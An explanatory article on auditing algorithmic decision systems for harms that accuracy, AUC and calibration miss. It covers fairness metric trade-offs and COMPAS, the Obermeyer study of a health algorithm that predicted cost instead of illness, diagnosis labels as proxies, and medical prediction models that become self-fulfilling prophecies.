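# Detecting harms from algorithmic systems that ordinary performance metrics do not reveal

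## What performance metrics measure and what an auditor needs to see

Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and public agencies use algorithms to score, rank and select people. A score may influence who gets a loan, which patient a clinic calls first or which benefit claim an investigator opens. The organisation that uses the algorithm on people is its operator. Developers and operators usually judge such a system by performance metrics, which summarise how well its outputs agree with recorded outcomes. A system can do well on these metrics and still harm the people it scores.

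An algorithm audit evaluates an algorithmic system in order to hold someone accountable for it. *Examining the Black Box*, a guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traces the practice to two older ones. The first is a long-standing method in social science, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. The second is financial auditing, in which auditors inspect a whole organisation against a set of rules. Algorithm audits differ widely in what the auditor gets to see.

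### Labels, errors and scores

Most of these systems learn from past records. Each record describes a person and includes a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted or whether police arrested a defendant again. Developers keep some records out of training as a test set, then compare the finished model's output for each person in that set with the person's label.

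When a model's output is yes or no, a confusion matrix shows the whole comparison between its predictions and the actual outcomes. For example, a model might screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom had the outcome, and flag 80.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Did not have the outcome | 50 (false positives) | 900 (true negatives) |

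Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly, here 930 of 1,000, or 93%. A model that flagged nobody would reach 95% and find none of the 50 people with the outcome. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a missed illness and a needless test rarely do equal harm. Analysts therefore report the errors separately. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags (50 of 950, about 5%), and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses (20 of 50, or 40%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (30 of 80, or 37.5%).

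Many models produce a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the score sorts people. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% have the outcome. A model that gave everyone the average rate would be calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

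### Averages and groups

All of these figures are averages over the people in the test set, so a large group can dominate them. Suppose a model is right for 95% of the 900 people in one group and 45% of the 100 people in another. It is right for 855 people in the larger group and 45 in the smaller, or 900 of 1,000. The developer can truthfully report 90% accuracy even though the model is less accurate than a coin toss for the smaller group.

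Group parity metrics are designed to expose such gaps. Some compare how often a system selects people from each group. The impact ratio, for example, divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If an employer's software selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67, and US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. Other parity metrics compare false positive rates, false negative rates or positive predictive values. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

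These metrics can conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, people who had the outcome receive an average score of x and people who did not receive an average score of y. In a group where a share p had the outcome, the overall average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires that average to equal p. If p differs between the groups, this can hold in both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. When p differs, an imperfect score that is calibrated in each group must therefore make larger errors, on average, about members of one group than about members of the other who had the same outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this result and shows that relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict. The theorem concerns average scores and does not extend to every metric.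 *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that a score can be calibrated in each group and also have the same AUC in each.

The conflict came to public notice through COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk rating. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their figures right. For any yes-or-no rating, the quantities obey a fixed relation, in which p is again the share of the group with the outcome:

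false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so the odds of recorded reoffending were about 1.04 and 0.64. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, false positive rates are proportional to these odds, and the rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high. An auditor who finds unequal error rates has found a real difference in how people fare, but the gap alone is not evidence of a defect in the model. It may follow from the recorded reoffending rates, which come from the labels.

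### Harms outside the test set

Accuracy, AUC and calibration are computed from two columns of data, the model's outputs and the recorded labels. Group parity metrics add a column for group membership. Two systems with identical columns get identical scores, even if one of them hurts people and the other does not, and computing more metrics from the same columns cannot reveal the difference. This is true almost by definition. The case for looking beyond these metrics also requires evidence that such harms occur, and there are at least four places to look for them.

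The label may be wrong for the purpose. Every label is to some degree a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked near the top, though none of them makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes as physiological events. Patients acquire those codes by having access to care, going to a doctor and getting the right tests, so the model was largely identifying people who use health care. Such a model can still look good when tested against the same billing codes. A widely used health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had the same weakness.

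Other harms come from what people do with the output. A high-risk score may lead to a longer sentence for a defendant, or it may lead to extra support, as with a score that US federal courts use in supervising people after conviction. The confusion matrix could be the same in both cases. Chouldechova analyzes the harsher use with a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The expected gap in penalties between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in how often each group is rated high-risk. With penalties of one and three years, and false positive rates of 40% and 20%, people who would not have reoffended serve almost five months longer on average in the first group than in the second. The test set does not record the sentences. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts,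 for instance when a doctor chooses a treatment because of it, and a test on old records cannot measure that effect.

Averages hide harm to subgroups, which may include groups that nobody thought to measure separately. *Gender Shades*, a study by Buolamwini and Gebru that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, tested commercial face-analysis software from three companies on photographs. It broke down the errors by gender, by skin type and by both together, and found that the software misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Comparing errors by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Identical selection rates can also hide bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel out in the totals while individuals still face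 different rules.

Finally, the relevant facts may never have been recorded. Labels are often selective. An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates that claim, so its data don't show how many of the uninvestigated claims were fraudulent. Staff decisions can also go unrecorded. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, recommends that organisations complete their demographic records, document patterns in missing data and log human interventions. Without logs of these interventions, an auditor can see who got an interview but cannot separate the software's effect from the caseworker's.

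Detecting these harms therefore takes data or access that the usual test set does not supply. Depending on the case, an auditor may need a second measure of the outcome, a comparison with people whom the system did not affect, a column for group membership, or a conversation with the staff who overrule the software.

### Whether more metrics would be enough

A developer could accept most of this and still object that the problem is using too few metrics. Thomas and Uminsky themselves recommend using several metrics instead of a single score, partly because it is harder to manipulate several at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses solely on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work.

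The objection is largely right for subgroups. If the test set records group membership, separate figures for each group would have revealed the model with 45% accuracy. But these figures are imprecise for small groups. An accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way in a group of 100 people, and about 30 in a group of 10. Ferrara argues that comparing raw figures with a fixed threshold raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and, for the smallest groups, show that there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

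A broader set of metrics can reveal a poor choice of label only if somebody has collected a better measure and thinks to use it. An operator with both cost records and health records can check a score against each, but if it has only billing codes, every metric it computes from them will share the same flaw. Harms that result from decisions are even harder to detect. Metrics can track what happens to people after the system goes live, but attributing a change to the system requires a comparison group or a credible substitute. Metrics also can't capture facts that nobody has recorded.

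An example from outside machine learning shows how wide the gap can be. In the 2000s, England set targets for waiting times in hospital emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by keeping patients in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen in less than four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been, according to work by Bevan and Hood cited by Thomas and Uminsky. Another statistic from the hospitals' own records would have had the same distortion, so a separate source was needed to reveal it.

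When groups have different outcome rates, calibration conflicts with equal error rates, so a complete list of fairness metrics will nearly always include a failed test. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that anyone who reports every available fairness metric must still justify which ones matter. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend gathering qualitative accounts and involving the people a system affects, because nobody can know in advance everything users will experience or which metrics would capture it. A longer list of metrics is still worth having because it would catch a good share of subgroup harm. For other kinds of harm, its value depends on new data, so the original argument for obtaining such data still holds.

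### Who audits, and with what access

The operator's or developer's own staff carry out an internal audit, and people independent of the operator carry out an external one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" more narrowly, for independent auditors whom the organisation hires, and call regulators, journalists and non-profit groups "third-party" auditors. The distinction matters because a hired auditor usually works under a contract that sets the scope of the audit, which can limit the auditor's independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes a bias audit, which tests one hypothesis about a system's inputs and outputs, from a regulatory inspection, which covers the whole system and the organisation around it. A clean result applies only to what the audit tested, so a bias audit that finds no difference between men and women does not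 show how the system treats disabled people.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels of access that recur in debates about auditing:

- With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. This is enough to send in two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The findings depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs to pass it.
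- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its internal parameters. The auditor can then trace how the model reaches a result and search for failures more efficiently. Partial views of the internals go by the name of grey-box access.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see the material around the model, such as documents, descriptions of training data and the results of internal tests. Staff who built or run the system can also explain it.

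These levels of access are not cumulative. An auditor with every parameter of a health-care model might still not learn that its label was a billing code, which a single page of documentation could reveal. Casper and colleagues' summary lists evaluations of data and development methods only under outside-the-box access. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that auditors should get, while Casper and colleagues judge it too little for a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that data and computing power mattered more than model access for estimating a fairness gap.

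### The right of access to personal data

Operators seldom volunteer any of this, but in Europe people scored by a system have their own legal right to request information. Article 15 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, lets anyone ask an organisation whether it is processing data about them. If it is, they can get a copy of the data, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients, the planned storage period and any available information on where the data came from. The organisation must also disclose any automated decision-making, including profiling. At least for fully automated decisions with serious effects, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person. Providing the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others.

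*The Right of Access*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, calls such a demand an access request. The copy is free and the person need not give a reason, according to Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The organisation normally has one month to answer, according to ISW Legal's *Right of access by the data subject*. The United Kingdom has an equivalent right.

Access requests are useful to an auditor because the data come from inside the operator's systems. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, points out that external audits otherwise depend on behaviour that outsiders can observe, and it treats access requests as a complementary source. One person's file cannot show how a group fares, so many people must each request their data and agree to combine the results.

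The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that could soon narrow the right by restricting requests with aims beyond data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute, as Turki reported in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor support clearer rules on abusive requests but object to treating such aims as a sign of abuse, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. The member states' governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament was still debating it in mid-November.

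## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to roughly 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The score predicted health-care costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

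### The score and the data behind it

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. Each year the software calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The inputs included age and sex but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from the programme.

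The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, observed between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, so lack of coverage cannot explain the results.

Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had both the scores and the claims data behind them, and knew which outcome the developer had trained the model to predict. Insurance claims showed what each patient went on to cost, and separate hospital records contained later diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. The hospital records made the audit possible because they measured illness separately from spending. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report.

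### Similar costs, unequal health

The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, so the researchers checked its scores against those costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The two groups had similar costs at every score level, so the model was well calibrated for both.

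The researchers then compared health instead of cost at the same scores, measuring health by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, based on laboratory results. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a gap that corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality according to clinical trial data.

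Both results can hold because equally ill patients can have different health-care costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The hospital's data could not show why, but earlier research suggests several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or child care. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that use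 of care can also depend on previous use and on whether patients recognise that they are ill. Low spending in one year may therefore lead to low spending in the next.

Suppose, in a simplified example, that Alice and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Alice lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Beth often misses appointments because she cannot leave work, and her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. A model trained on past claims correctly predicts that neither woman's costs will change next year. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs of at least $12,000, Alice gets a nurse and Beth does not. Even with perfect cost predictions, a patient with Beth's access to care would need six conditions to get the same score as Alice does with four.

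A comparison of selection rates would have led an auditor to look for bias against white patients. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, well below the 0.8 warning level. Black patients qualified more often because they were sicker, but not as often as their health warranted.

### Training the model on other labels

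To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method for each, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers tested the models on the one-third of the data that they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

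| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but its share of avoidable costs was only half a percentage point lower, so a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by the change. Total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions were all defensible labels, and the usual performance figures did not show how differently Black patients would fare under each.

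The paper is better known for its estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers produced that figure in a separate simulation, without training a new model. They used the commercial scores to compare white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it. When the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they gave that patient the white patient's place. They repeated this until the Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally ill.

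The simulation shows the size of the disparity, not what a new label would achieve, because it selected patients by race and used their recorded health. A working model would have to predict health in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say the rise to 46.5% came from replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the experiment that made this change produced a figure of 26.7%.

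### What became of the product

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

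News reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate but did not address the finding that cost was a poor guide to who needed help.

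Optum also called the study's conclusions "misleading," saying that health systems use many other kinds of data to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. A company spokesman said that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

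Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity, at least at this hospital. In the study's data, 19.2% of the patients who joined the hospital's programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have produced 26.9%.

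The researchers and the manufacturer planned to keep working on better health labels for a future version. The 2019 paper and the press coverage leave open whether a corrected version reached hospitals and how the New York inquiry ended.

### Diagnoses are also a proxy

A count of chronic conditions measures illness more closely than cost does, but like the billing codes for stroke, it depends on who gets to a doctor. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such tools, acknowledges that barriers to care can distort health labels too. Laboratory tests only partly solve the problem, because doctors don't test patients who never come in, just as welfare agencies don't know whether people they never checked committed fraud.

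Measuring this distortion requires a group of people who all had the same test, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. UK Biobank, a large British research project, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 186,449 participants with their medical records. Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes or treatment for it. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to diagnose a borderline case. But even among people with the most severe unrecorded anaemia, only 54% had a diagnosis or treatment on record five years later.

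Some of the gaps favoured disadvantaged groups. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, the share with a record five years later was 14 percentage points higher for non-white participants than for white ones, and 11 points higher in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. But when the researchers adjusted for age, deprivation and other factors, they found that non-white participants waited longer for a diabetes record. An auditor therefore can't assume that diagnoses always understate illness in a disadvantaged group, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

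Jeong and colleagues also compared models trained to predict recorded diagnoses with models trained to predict the blood test results from the same inputs. They used each model to select 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetic-range results, 23% fewer with reduced kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia.

For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. Among those who were undiagnosed but had diabetic-range results, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. To do so, the blood-test model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those selected had such a result. Part of the ethnic difference may come from the test, HbA1c, which can give higher results for South Asian and Black people than for white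 people with the same blood sugar. That doubt also applies to the diabetes gap in the American study, which used the same marker, but not to the gap in blood pressure.

### How an auditor can look for a wrong target

The playbook turns the American study into a general method. The auditor first asks staff what decision the score informs and writes down what the score should ideally predict. The auditor then finds out what the model actually predicts, which may take persistence. In the playbook's example, the team that uses the software says it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that "risk" means cost.

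The auditor then sorts people into bands by score and plots the average outcome in each band, separately for each group. If the groups' lines match for the model's own label but differ for a measure closer to the algorithm's purpose, the label is probably unsuitable for that purpose. Repeating the plot with several measures guards against flaws in any one of them. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that no automated check can replace the first step, because someone has to decide what the algorithm is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should also identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

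The same approach works when the better measure has to be assembled from several kinds of data. Many US emergency departments decide whom to see first using an index based partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one hospital, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and analysts translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index identified those conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

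Comparing labels doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

The choice of comparison matters more, because it can change which model looks best. In the UK Biobank study, researchers tested four models for anaemia, each trained on a different label. The model trained to predict who would receive a diagnosis within five years ranked first against later diagnoses and last against the blood samples. An auditor with only medical records would have picked the model that was worst at finding anaemia. Agreement between two labels from the same records is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

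*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test. The auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not predict, such as race. After calibrating the scores separately for each outcome, the auditor compares the prediction errors. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes significantly better than the unacceptable one, and any other result is inconclusive. When Coston tried the test on models that predicted first-year law school grades, they passed for gender but not for race.

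The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the students in the data were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, of about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades. Neither forecast uses any information about the individual student, so race starts with a lower loss, and calibration does not remove that advantage. The test also depends on suspecting the right outcome. The health-care score placed the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, so checking whether the score tracked race would have missed the problem.

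Some fields have no better label for comparison. Universities, for example, have past admissions decisions but no agreed measure of an applicant's quality. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied how a model absorbs bias from such decisions. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's. Their models used embeddings, or numerical summaries of text, of the applications. Gender was not an input, but it could be predicted from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. For every point they added for men and subtracted for women, the male version of an application gained about 1.8 points in predicted score relative to the female version.

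The proposed remedy changes the inputs. Experts define hundreds of relevant criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and a language model scores each application on them. Models trained on these scores chose groups of students that were better qualified and had smaller gender disparities. The researchers could verify this because they had added the bias themselves, but the same check is not possible with real decisions whose bias is unknown.

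The playbook advises auditors to focus on the target rather than the inputs, because a biased target produces a biased model whatever the inputs are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) qualifies that advice by showing that when the target is biased, removing some inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome.

An operator can also collect data on the true outcome if it is measurable. One organisation described in the playbook wanted to find people with uncontrolled diabetes, but many of its patients had never had a blood sugar test. It trained a model only on patients with test results, used it to estimate the risk for everyone else, and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods.

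## Medical prediction models that stay accurate while patients do worse

The health-care score that predicted cost had an unsuitable label, but a model with a suitable label can also harm patients if doctors use its predictions to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such a model can leave one group of patients worse off while ranking patients by risk as well as before, or even better. Doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts a bad outcome, that outcome follows, and the records then seem to confirm the prediction.

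### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The paper's hypothetical example is a medical centre that treats people with end-stage cancer. Radiotherapy has side effects, so the centre decides to offer it only to patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding the treatment from the patients it would help most.

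Some invented numbers show what happens to the metrics. Suppose the centre used to treat everyone, and 60 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months, compared with 30 of 100 with slow-growing tumours. The model flags fast-growing tumours as high-risk, and doctors stop treating the flagged patients because they consider treatment futile. Among the next 200 patients, deaths in the flagged group rise from 60 to 75.

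| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 75 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 30 | 30 |
| Share of deaths that the model flagged | 60 of 90 (67%) | 75 of 105 (71%) |
| Share of survivors that it did not flag | 70 of 110 (64%) | 70 of 95 (74%) |
| Accuracy | 65% | 72.5% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.73 |

For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of the two shares in the middle of the table. Both shares and accuracy rise even though 15 more people die. Those 15 people would have survived with treatment and counted as false positives, but they count as true positives because they die without it.

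### When a higher AUC means harm

The theorem covers a simple setting. Each patient has one yes-or-no feature X, such as a fast-growing tumour. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient survives, and Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. The model estimates the chance of survival from X, and doctors treat only the patients whose estimate is above a threshold. The theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the two groups defined by X, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

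Under these assumptions, the model changes the treatment of exactly one group. Withdrawing treatment from group x does harm if

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) > P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)

which means that patients in the group survive more often with treatment than without it. In the example, the two probabilities are 40% and 25%. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This is certain to happen if treatment does not reduce survival in either group. A centre that withdraws an effective treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis therefore gets both harm and an AUC that holds steady or rises. The model's accuracy on past records appears in neither condition, so even an excellent validation study does not rule out harm.

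With two groups, the AUC depends on how far apart their outcomes are. If it rises and only one group's treatment has changed, then either the group with the worse prognosis did even worse or the group with the better prognosis did even better. An auditor can tell which by finding out whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
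|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes much preventive medicine, such as giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. Suppose no one in the two groups of 100 was treated at first, and treating the flagged group then cut its deaths from 60 to 40. The AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.55 even though treatment saved 20 people, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

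The table is valid only under the theorem's assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to check models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation, but they do not recommend it for new models.

### Calibration and retraining

Checking calibration would at first expose the change at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 60% of flagged patients would die and 75% did. However, an influx of sicker patients could produce the same gap. Researchers also check calibration much less often than ranking, and a common response to a drifted model is to retrain it on recent records.

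Retraining would hide the harm. The new model would learn from the untreated patients that fast-growing tumours carry a 75% risk of death. It would be calibrated again, its AUC would still be 0.73, and doctors would have a stronger reason to withhold treatment. The next patients' records would match its predictions, so further retraining would leave the model unchanged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, calls such a model performatively stable and warns that a stable model may be far from the best one.

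Retraining a model can also undo its benefits. If treatment cuts the death rate in the flagged group from 60% to 40%, a model retrained on the new records will predict a 40% risk for those patients. That prediction is accurate only if they are still treated, but doctors may mistake it for the risk without treatment and decide treatment is unnecessary.

The paper's second result concerns models that stay calibrated without retraining. Write π₀(x) = 1 if doctors treated group x before deployment and 0 if they did not, and π₁(x) for the same thing afterwards. The change in the group's survival rate is then

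[π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)]

or the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction for the group equalled the old survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the new rate, so the change must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding treatment.

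That conclusion holds for the predicted outcome but not necessarily for the model's overall value. If the centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, who did not benefit from it, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, regulators' guidance does not yet deal with this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both call for monitoring after deployment, but mainly of predictive performance.

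### Data that would reveal the harm

An auditor of the cancer centre would first need treatment records, because death records show only that more flagged patients died, not that these patients had stopped getting radiotherapy. The auditor could then compare deaths before and after deployment, separately for each group. With only 100 flagged patients in each period, the estimated increase of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points. Other changes in care over the same period could explain some or all of the increase.

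A comparison group helps separate these causes. Suppose a similar hospital never adopted the model, and deaths among its patients with fast-growing tumours rose from 60 to 65 per 100 over the same period. The best estimate of the model's effect would then be 10 extra deaths per 100 patients instead of 15. The two hospitals may still differ in ways that affect survival, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of doctors to have access to the model or not. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their patients' average outcomes shows whether access to the model helped or harmed patients.

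This evidence is easier to collect before doctors change what they do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another example of selective labels, a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support, to patients if a model puts their chance of survival below 10%. ECMO might improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital would not notice, because none of them would receive it.

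Randomised trials of prediction models are becoming more common in medicine and criminal justice, but operators can rarely run a new one each time they update a model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that a new model could plausibly produce. In a simulation of bail decisions, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the method put the average outcome for a retrained model between 0.62 and 0.74. The true value was 0.73, and an earlier method gave a range three times as wide.

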